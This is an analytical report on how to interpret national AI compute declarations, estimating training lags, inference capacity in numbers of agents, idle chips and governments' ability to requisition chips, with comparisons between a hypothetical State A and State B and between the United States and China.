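Better algorithms and data continue to reduce the training computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. State B would then need about ten months to reach the level that State A can reach today, because ln(2.4) / ln(3) is about 0.8 years. State A benefits from the same improvements, so State B would stay about ten months behind.

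Threefold a year is near the low end of the estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of between about three- and fourfold a year. One is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year but attributed only part of this to better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found a factor of 7.5 over roughly a year and a half, which is also between three- and fourfold a year.

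More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives a higher figure still. It tracks the least training computing that any model so far has needed to reach each level of capability. That makes it particularly relevant to a country following a leader, but it also counts the savings that followers make by copying.

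These rates are very uncertain because companies seldom publish how much computing they use for training, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful. Some of the measured savings are also misleading, because when a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, researchers usually count only the computing used to train the small model.

The next table converts the gaps into months. The second column holds both stocks constant. The other two assume that every stock grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate China's ministry reported for the year to September 2026, and that training runs grow equally fast. The last column uses the roughly sevenfold American lead over China in computing capacity.

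| Fall in computing needed each year | A and B, constant stocks | A and B, growing stocks | United States and China, growing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |

At tenfold growth a year, China should be about seven months behind. That is close to what Barry measured in cybersecurity and about twice Raschka's overall figure. China's performance is therefore less surprising than its tenth of the world's chips suggests. Computing can matter a great deal and still give a lead of only a few months, because everyone is improving so fast.

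The calculation is rough. It assumes that the size of a country's training runs is proportional to its stock, whereas Kimi K2.5's run was an eleventh of GPT-5's. New algorithms may also help the state with more computing capacity more. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for newer inventions, State B will gain less than State A from the same idea, and its lag will be longer than the table suggests. However, the experiment used very little compute by current standards, and nobody has repeated it at the scale of a modern training run.

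### How a follower saves computing

China's labs could be doing better than expected from their chips because their own methods are unusually good. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the performance of its earlier Kimi K3 to original architecture, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a more efficient way of handling long texts. But the statistical evidence that Chinese labs are unusually efficient is weak. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently as they did.

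Microsoft's advantage probably comes largely from synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. Epoch AI cites the company's Phi models as a good example. A related technique, distillation, trains a model directly on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the computing used to train the original.

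A company can distil a rival's model without permission by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude this way, according to Denain and Wu. Distillation helps a follower catch up cheaply, but the follower can't use it to learn skills that the stronger model lacks.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it, and Chinese labs released no flagship models for about two months, which some people took as proof that they had relied on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index. 佘 considers this a clear counterexample. But Maier points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement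 learning. Moonshot could have kept using data it had already collected, and two months is too short to tell how it would manage without new data.

Published research helps a follower avoid failed experiments. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier should be able to spend a larger share of its computing on final runs, since it can see what worked for others. The evidence is thin, because Z.ai doesn't fit that pattern and MiniMax does, but with a share that falls to about 12 percent if its video models are left out. A follower can benefit even when nothing is published, because rumours spread and a rival's product proves that something can be done.

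Open weights save even more compute. Any state can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and have a model about three months behind the public frontier without training anything. It could then improve the model with its own reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A declaration of zero chips would therefore be weak evidence of what models a state could obtain, though the state would still need chips to run them.

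Stealing a closed model's parameters would eliminate the gap, at least for a while. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 is 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief would want to keep the theft secret, so outsiders can't easily estimate how much theft contributes. Chinese models have stayed several months behind, which is some evidence that their developers aren't regularly stealing the latest American ones, but a government could use a stolen model without releasing it.

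State A has some control over how much its rival, B, can reduce the computing it needs by learning from A's models and research. If A stopped selling access to its best models and published less research, B would have less to learn from, and its lag would probably grow towards the lag expected from its own computing alone. A could not take back models whose weights are already public. The same two declarations could therefore imply different lags depending on how open the leading companies are.

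### The largest connected site

A state can have plenty of chips but no single site large enough for a major training run. During ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of data and then combine their results, usually after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, one set of results is about 2 terabytes. Sending it between two cities over a link of one terabit per second would take 16 seconds, and many of the chips might be idle during that time. Inside a data centre, thousands of fast links carry the data in parallel.

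Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and combines this with data on Huawei's chip sales. The paper estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

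SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make it just under 20 times as large. By either estimate, the American advantage at the largest site is at least double the sevenfold advantage in national totals.

The difference will probably persist for some time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then, Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site, 26 times as many.

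Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. If Huawei used all the site's chips for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, it could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as State B's run and 38 times as much as Kimi K2.5's. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could do at least 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4's training run. China's sites are therefore large enough for its companies to train models like those they have released, but may be too small for them to match the largest American runs.

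The example of States A and B assumed that each could use a tenth of its stock on one job. For B that means 88,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger has. Cottier and Bye searched widely for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match Horinger. If B's largest site were instead the size of Horinger's first building, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, a 90-day run there would reach only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. State A's lead would grow from 2.4-fold to 11-fold, although the national totals would not change.

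China is trying to make the location of its computing centres matter less. In December 2025 it switched on a network that connects centres in 40 cities, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The network's operators say that it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This figure calls for caution, because Introl is a vendor and because efficiency depends on how often the sites have to exchange results. A company could reduce the exchanges by letting each site train alone for many steps at a time, but the resulting model might be worse.

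Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and leaves open whether the claim is true. If it is, a Chinese company can already do a large training run on domestic hardware, with fewer than half as many chips as Horinger has.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is running the model on practice tasks, so separate data centres can each generate attempts and send back only the results. They need updated parameters from time to time but don't have to exchange data after every step. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the national total could come to matter more, and the largest site less, as developers devote a larger share of their computing to reinforcement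 learning.

For now, a declaration should give the national total, the capacity of each of the state's largest clusters, and the speed of any links that let those clusters train a model together. A state could do this without revealing where the clusters are. If State B declared that its 0.88 million H100-equivalents included no cluster above 19,000, State A could reasonably expect smaller training runs than the total alone implied. State A would also want to know how quickly State B could connect its clusters or build a bigger one.

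## Estimating how many AI systems a state could run

A trained model is a computer file, and a state can copy it as often as it likes. But each copy needs chips to run, so inference capacity limits how many AI systems a state can run at once. Estimates usually count agents. An agent here is one running session of a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. To estimate the number of agents, an official divides the number of tokens the state's chips can process per second by the number each agent needs per second.

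### Reading the input and writing the output

Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast chips process a request's input, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast they generate the answer. While processing the input, the chips store their results in memory, in a key-value cache. For each token of the answer, they must then fetch the model's parameters and this cache from memory.

*AgentPerfBench* (2026), a set of hardware tests for agents, gives figures for an H100, which can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Suppose 80 users each send 512 tokens of input. In the reading stage, the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all 40,960 tokens, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the writing stage, it can use each parameter for only 80 tokens, one per user. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the chip does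 about 80 operations per byte, and its arithmetic units are idle for almost three-quarters of the time.

With a single user, the chips' arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. The next table applies Epoch AI's May 2026 formulas to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. It assumes the hardware reaches its peak speeds.

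| Requests at once | Total output (tokens per second) | Output per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 766 |
| 13,000 | 667,000 | 51 |

The first hundred users hardly slow each other down. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and each new user slows the others.

Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples writing speed when memory bandwidth is the limit and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

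Chips differ in how many users they need before arithmetic speed limits their output. Peak speed divided by memory bandwidth is 295 operations per byte for the H100, 250 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 37 for the H20. With 30 users and a simple model, an H20 could therefore generate text slightly faster than an H100, but with 200 users it would be far slower. Kimi K2.6 needs more users to reach the arithmetic limit than these figures suggest, because each token uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters, while the tokens of a large group together use nearly all of them.

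### A ceiling from arithmetic

The simplest estimate ignores memory and asks how many agents the chips' arithmetic could support:

agents = peak FLOP/s × share of stock used × utilisation ÷ (2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second)

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Suppose each state uses half its stock, at 20 percent utilisation, to run a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. Each agent writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read, so it needs 4 TFLOP/s.

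| Step | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stock, 16-bit | 2,114 EFLOP/s | 874 EFLOP/s |
| Half the stock | 1,057 EFLOP/s | 437 EFLOP/s |
| At 20 percent utilisation | 211 EFLOP/s | 87 EFLOP/s |
| Divided by 4 TFLOP/s per agent | 53 million agents | 22 million agents |

A model ten times larger, with 400 billion parameters per token, would cut these to 5.3 million and 2.2 million.

The 20 percent utilisation figure is a compromise. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), a paper on hardware design, puts the utilisation of arithmetic units in single digits while a model is writing output, but Epoch AI's comparison with real test runs gave 65 percent for work limited by arithmetic. The number of agents could therefore be three times too high or too low, although A's 2.4-fold lead would hold if both states were equally efficient.

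A more serious problem is that the ceiling counts only the tokens an agent writes, while most of the tokens it processes are ones it reads. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed.

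Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output as typical of coding agents. If the chips had to process all that input from scratch, each output token would need 26 times as much arithmetic, and the ceilings would fall to 2 million agents for State A and 840,000 for State B. Caching earlier results avoids most of this work, but only if the cache has room for them. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA and Nebius in which a server without extra storage spent 60 percent of its input processing on text it had already processed in the same session.

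### When memory is the limit

Keeping the cache saves arithmetic but uses memory bandwidth, because the chips must read an agent's whole cache for every token it writes. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of context (the text the agent is working with) and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 0.22 TB/s of bandwidth just to read its cache.

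The next table gives the lower of the arithmetic and bandwidth ceilings. The bandwidth ceiling assumes that half of each state's stock reaches 30 percent of its peak bandwidth, the figure Epoch AI found for Nvidia chips.

| Context per agent | State A | State B | A's lead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 53 million | 22 million | 2.4 | Arithmetic |
| 25,000 tokens | 25 million | 18 million | 1.4 | Bandwidth |
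| 128,000 tokens | 4.9 million | 3.5 million | 1.4 | Bandwidth |

Long contexts therefore reduce the number of agents each state can run and narrow A's lead, provided the agents reuse their caches. If the agents keep reading new documents instead, arithmetic speed matters more and A's lead widens again.

Serving several users with each memory read also helps less when contexts are long, because users share the model's parameters but each has a separate cache. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) ran engineering agents on a single local device. Once they had accumulated more than 100,000 tokens of context, five agents running together had about the same combined writing speed as one. The main model ran at only 20 to 30 percent of the speed the device's bandwidth should have allowed, similar to Epoch AI's figure for much larger systems.

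Memory size can also limit how many AI systems a state can run. *AgentPerfBench* calculates that with 32,000 tokens of context, an H100's memory fills up at about 14 requests. An agent waiting for a program to finish needs no arithmetic, but its cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it elsewhere. The two states have about the same total memory, roughly 173 million gigabytes for State A and 176 million for State B, at 128 gigabytes per 910C and 96 per H20.

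### Tests on real chips

All these ceilings leave out the time the chips spend reading the parameters, which for small groups of chips can take longer than anything else. A server with eight H100s has a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, or about 8 TB/s at 30 percent of peak. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so the server can read them only about 16 times a second. Without speculative decoding, it couldn't give even one group of users 50 tokens a second each. A rack of 72 GB200s could do so with about a seventh of its usable bandwidth, leaving the rest for caches.

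Artificial Analysis's agent benchmark sets targets for writing speed and for the wait before the first token, according to NVIDIA. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Wccftech reported 57.5 agents per GB300 but only 1.4 per H200. The arithmetic ceiling would be 125 for a GB300 and 49 for an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100. The ceiling is therefore about twice the reported number for the GB300 and 35 times the reported number for the H200, though part of the gap comes from using a larger model.

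The number of agents a chip can run also depends heavily on the speed each agent needs. In SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 running the same model produced 255 tokens per second in total when each user got 75, enough for 3.4 users. When each user got 100, the total fell to 117, enough for 1.2 users. Raising each user's speed by a third therefore cut the number of users by about two-thirds.

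These results allow a rougher but more realistic estimate for State A. Half of its H100s could run about 700,000 agents if they performed as well as H200s. Half of its B200s could run about 850,000 at SemiAnalysis's rate for 75 tokens per second, or as many as 14 million if State A linked them into large racks and they matched the GB300. The total is between about 1.5 million and 15 million, well below the ceiling of 53 million.

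There is no such check for State B's 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI in its benchmark. The code is public, so anyone with enough 910Cs could run the test, but if State B ran it, it might tune its chips badly to look weak.

The two states would also have to agree on what one agent is. SemiAnalysis's test for coding agents counts a session and all the subagents it starts as a single unit. A state that counted every subagent separately could report several times as many agents from the same chips.

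### Estimates for the whole world

Epoch AI used its model of Kimi K2.6 to estimate how many tokens per second the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce at the end of 2025. These chips numbered about 3.4 million and made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. With short inputs, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second after losses. The last column of the table shows Epoch AI's totals divided by 50 tokens per second.

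| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

The same chips could therefore run 400 million agents or 10 million, depending on how much text the agents read. The 10 million figure is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new and did not model the reuse of text from earlier steps.

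Epoch AI also roughly estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. Many of the declared chips will already be running customers' work. A government that wanted millions of agents for its own projects would have to take capacity from those customers, although it could probably do this faster than it could build new data centres.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) later estimated how many agents could run at the end of 2027. They started with projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted these shipments into GB300-equivalents, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run. The result depends heavily on which AI model the agents use.

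| Model the agents run on | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, full range | 30 million to 170 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 million to 60 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion |

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, describes the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound that assumes models that take little compute to run. If Li and Bye used a rate similar to the benchmark's 57.5 agents per GB300, dividing the figure by that rate suggests a world supply of about 33 million GB300-equivalents. With that supply, each chip could run only one to five agents using a frontier model.

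Li and Bye calculate that, because agents can run day and night, the frontier agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This comparison does not account for the quality of the work. The estimate is best read as what the hardware could support if all of it ran agents. Companies will need many of the chips for training and research, and delays in building data centres could leave others idle.

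### How fast inference capacity is growing

Li combines the Inference Performance Index with chip sales data and estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. An official who tracked only computing speed would have missed more than half of the increase in capacity to run agents.

Memory bandwidth would have been a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped worldwide has reached 68 million to 75 million TB/s and has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Its May analysis projected that inference capacity would grow more slowly, by 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. The index probably gives a higher figure because it also accounts for new systems' larger memories and faster links between chips.

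The growth of a state's capacity to run AI systems depends on which chips it can get. Suppose State A buys 100,000 GB300s. Its 16-bit total rises by 250 EFLOP/s, or 12 percent. But each GB300 has 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, so the new chips could do two and a half times as much agent work as A's million H100s. If export controls keep State B from buying such systems and its own industry can't make something similar, its capacity will grow much more slowly than the world average.

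Models are also getting cheaper to run. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, so the capacity of a fixed stock of chips would grow less than 13-fold a year, but the stock could still run many more agents of the same ability each year.

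### A better use for a declaration

A declared stock probably reveals more about how many agents a state can run than about which models it can build. State B could repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run with a quarter of one percent of its chips, or skip training and download a better model. But with half as many chips of the same kinds, a state can run only about half as many copies of the same model, wherever the model came from. Because models can't run without chips, the stock limits the number of agents much as launchers limited the number of usable missiles. Unlike the limit set by launchers, this one keeps rising as software improves and models get smaller.

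A comparison between two states is more reliable than the estimate for either one. Estimates for the same chips can differ 60-fold depending on the AI model, but most of that uncertainty cancels out if both states run the same model. State A could then run 2.4 times as many AI systems as state B if arithmetic is the limit, or 1.4 times as many if memory bandwidth is. A's lead could be much larger if its chips are in 72-chip racks and B's aren't. Chips rented abroad could also change the comparison.

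### Weak agents and strong agents

A million weak agents are not comparable to a million strong ones, so an estimate of how many agents a state could run is of little use unless it specifies the model.

How much a model's strength matters depends on the task. The chips that run one copy of a large model could run about ten copies of a model a tenth of the size. Suppose the small model solves a certain problem in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten copies will succeed about 65 percent of the time, so the large model is the better choice only if it succeeds more often than that. This comparison applies to problems where a computer can recognise the right answer, such as finding a flaw in a program or proving a theorem. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one succeeds is usually below 65 percent.

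If the small model never solves the problem, more copies won't help. According to Stewart, results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark showed in autumn 2026 that the best models could not yet automate AI research and development. A state with 50 million such agents would therefore still need human researchers.

The same chips can also run fewer copies of an AI system at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6 percent of its computing capacity. A few fast agents may be more useful than many slow ones for a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before.

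An official can answer part of the objection by choosing a reference model and calculating how many copies of it each state could run. The best open-weight model is a sensible choice because both states can download it. SALT II used a similar convention, counting every missile of a type as carrying several warheads once one missile of that type had been tested with them. The result shows what each state could do even if it had no better model of its own.

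The official should then repeat the calculation for the best model each state is known to have. If State A had a model ten times larger than the reference model and kept it secret from State B, A could run at most 5.3 million copies of it, while B could run 22 million copies of the reference model. B would have four times as many agents and might be well ahead in routine work, such as scanning software for known kinds of flaws, but A might be well ahead in research.

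## Reading what the total leaves out

Even if State A's declaration is true and complete, State B still doesn't know what A is using its chips for, whether they all have power, how quickly A's government could take them over, or how many more will arrive next year. Some of these unknowns matter more than A's 2.4-fold lead in peak speed, even without considering algorithms, open weights and theft.

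### What the chips are doing

The companies that build the best models use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table's last column compares each estimate with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of running chips |
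|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | about 9.9 million | not estimated | 62% |

Nobody has a full breakdown of the last row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and that in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its own to choose posts and advertisements for users. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on images, biology and robots use some of the rest.

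Developers also divide their own chips among several uses. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development computing in 2024. If that share held in 2025, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models used only about 5 percent of its total computing. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI.

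A state can therefore make large changes in how it uses its chips. In the earlier example, each state used a tenth of its stock for one 90-day training run at 35 percent utilisation. The table shows what happens if either state raises that share to half.

| Share of stock | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.75 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50 percent | 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

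If only A made the change, its run would be 12 times as large as B's. If only B did, B's run would be twice as large as A's, although A has far more chips. Either state could make the change without altering its declaration. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result tenfold a year, a run five times as large would bring the same gain as about eight months of such progress.

A would have some trouble doing this. Half of its stock is 1.07 million H100-equivalents, so it would need either a single site approaching the size of Colossus 2 or very good links between smaller ones. It would also have to take chips from researchers or customers, and customers would notice. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours when it ran short of computing. A rival could watch for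 limits like these and for rising rental prices, but both also appear when ordinary demand is strong. Epoch AI attributes a 30 percent rise in rental prices in early 2026 mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Chips without power and chips without customers

A declared chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch assumed a delay of three to six months between sale and operation rather than observing idle chips. It based the assumption partly on statements by the American cloud company CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that installation took about three months and later that year that it took weeks. Even a short delay leaves a large share of the chips idle when the world's stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025.

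A lack of electricity can make the delay much longer. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. TechRadar quotes him as blaming a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to house and power the hardware.

Amazon had the same problem a year later. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, relays a Business Insider report on the company's internal documents. Amazon was keeping racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in warehouses because their intended data centres had enough floor space but not enough power. It expected about $5 billion worth of racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that. At roughly $40,000 a chip, Epoch AI's price for the similar B300, $3 billion would buy at most 75,000 chips. That is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger.

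The report doesn't establish how many racks were waiting or for how long, and Amazon says it is good practice to keep hardware near a site until the power is ready. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) takes the case as evidence that chips are easier to buy than power. By contrast, CNAS had argued in May that the tightest limit on American companies was moving from power to chip production. But CNAS also notes that the limit varies by company, and Amazon may have secured more chips than its rivals.

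Reports about China mostly describe chips that have power but no customers. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, which cited Chinese news outlets as saying that up to 80 percent of newly built computing was unused. A few months later, TechRadar reported that many Chinese data centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives a lower utilisation rate, under 5 percent, but that figure covers ordinary processors in private companies' servers and is weak evidence about AI chips.

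These figures are old and second-hand, and China has added a great deal of capacity since. But the problem probably remains, because Xinhua was still describing efficient use as the industry's new challenge in September 2026.

China is short of AI chips yet leaves many of them idle, probably because the idle ones are in the wrong places or don't work well together. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names two obstacles to pooling them: the delay in sending data over long distances, and the mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software. A company that wants 50,000 identical chips in one building can make little use of 50 half-empty centres with 1,000 assorted chips each.

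The reason a chip is idle matters to a rival. If the chip lacks customers, its owner could use it tomorrow, but if it lacks power, it may be useless for a year. If a quarter of State A's computing were waiting for electricity and all of State B's were ready, A's usable lead would fall from 2.4-fold to 1.8-fold.

An official can check roughly whether a state has enough power for its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, and that a GB200 needs about 2,090. If the GB200 figure is used for A's B200s, A's whole stock would need about 2.5 gigawatts, plus more for cooling. If A had only 2 gigawatts for this equipment, it could run only about four-fifths of the stock, measured by power.

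### How quickly a government could take over private chips

Both the American and the Chinese governments have legal powers that could turn a commercial stock into a national one. In the United States, the main one is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. A company that breaks its other contracts to comply is protected from claims for damages. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large clusters relied on the act. But Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so courts might have to decide how far it applies to a cloud company's business. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years, so a rival would need to check that it was in force.

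China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, lets the authorities requisition civilian property and facilities after the state has ordered mobilisation. Owners must hand them over but receive compensation.

Beijing has also been building the means to find and connect spare computing in peacetime. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a nationwide assessment of data centres by the state planning agency and a plan for a state-run cloud service to sell their surplus. The industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies to connect the centres. By September 2026, according to Xinhua, China had built more than 70 data routes between computing hubs and major regions and approved 17 regional connection points. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported the next month that new guidelines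 from the central authorities again called for a national computing network.

By March, a national platform had connected 73 percent of China's official computing capacity. The platform shows officials where spare capacity is, but it doesn't give them control of the chips. They may still have no way to stop a private company's job and start their own.

The United States has no comparable network, but fewer organizations control its chips. To raise the training share from 10 to 50 percent, State A would have to redirect about 0.86 million H100-equivalents. That is half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and less than a fifth of what Google owned. If A's stock were as concentrated as the American one, its government might need to order only two or three companies to redirect their chips.

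How quickly a government could take over chips depends on what it wants them to do. An operator can stop most work within hours and load a finished model in its place, so a government that wanted more AI agents could probably have them within days of an order. It could give that order to the cloud company that owns the chips, even where the AI developer has no control over them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to switch the chips that run their models on other companies' cloud services to research.

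Redirecting chips to training would take longer, because the new user needs a suitable cluster and software that runs on it. SpaceX's agreement to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, shows that a very large site can change users by ordinary contract, but both companies already knew how to use that kind of hardware. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A government can requisition chips in a day, but if the new user has no software that works on them, someone has to write it first. If the government also wanted to move the chips into one building, it would face the same wait for installation and power as any buyer.

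### Next year's chips

Stocks of AI chips are growing so fast that a year's new supply can exceed everything a state already has. This is a much bigger concern than the reload missiles that worried people in the 1970s.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, combines the two companies' published plans with estimates of their production. It puts the 2026 figure at about 4 percent on assumptions generous to Huawei, and under 3 percent on more ordinary ones.

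The ministry's total rose by about 1,000 EFLOP/s between December 2025 and September 2026, equivalent to about 1 million H100s. That is more than Huawei's estimated output for the whole year. The difference could come from other Chinese makers, foreign chips and older deliveries that came into use only during this period.

Huawei's output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by adding up the chips that each supply of memory could support.

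| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Over a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if China's memory industry expanded 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

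A change in American policy could add far more. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than its own industry could make in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also more than double the total that China's ministry reported for September 2026.

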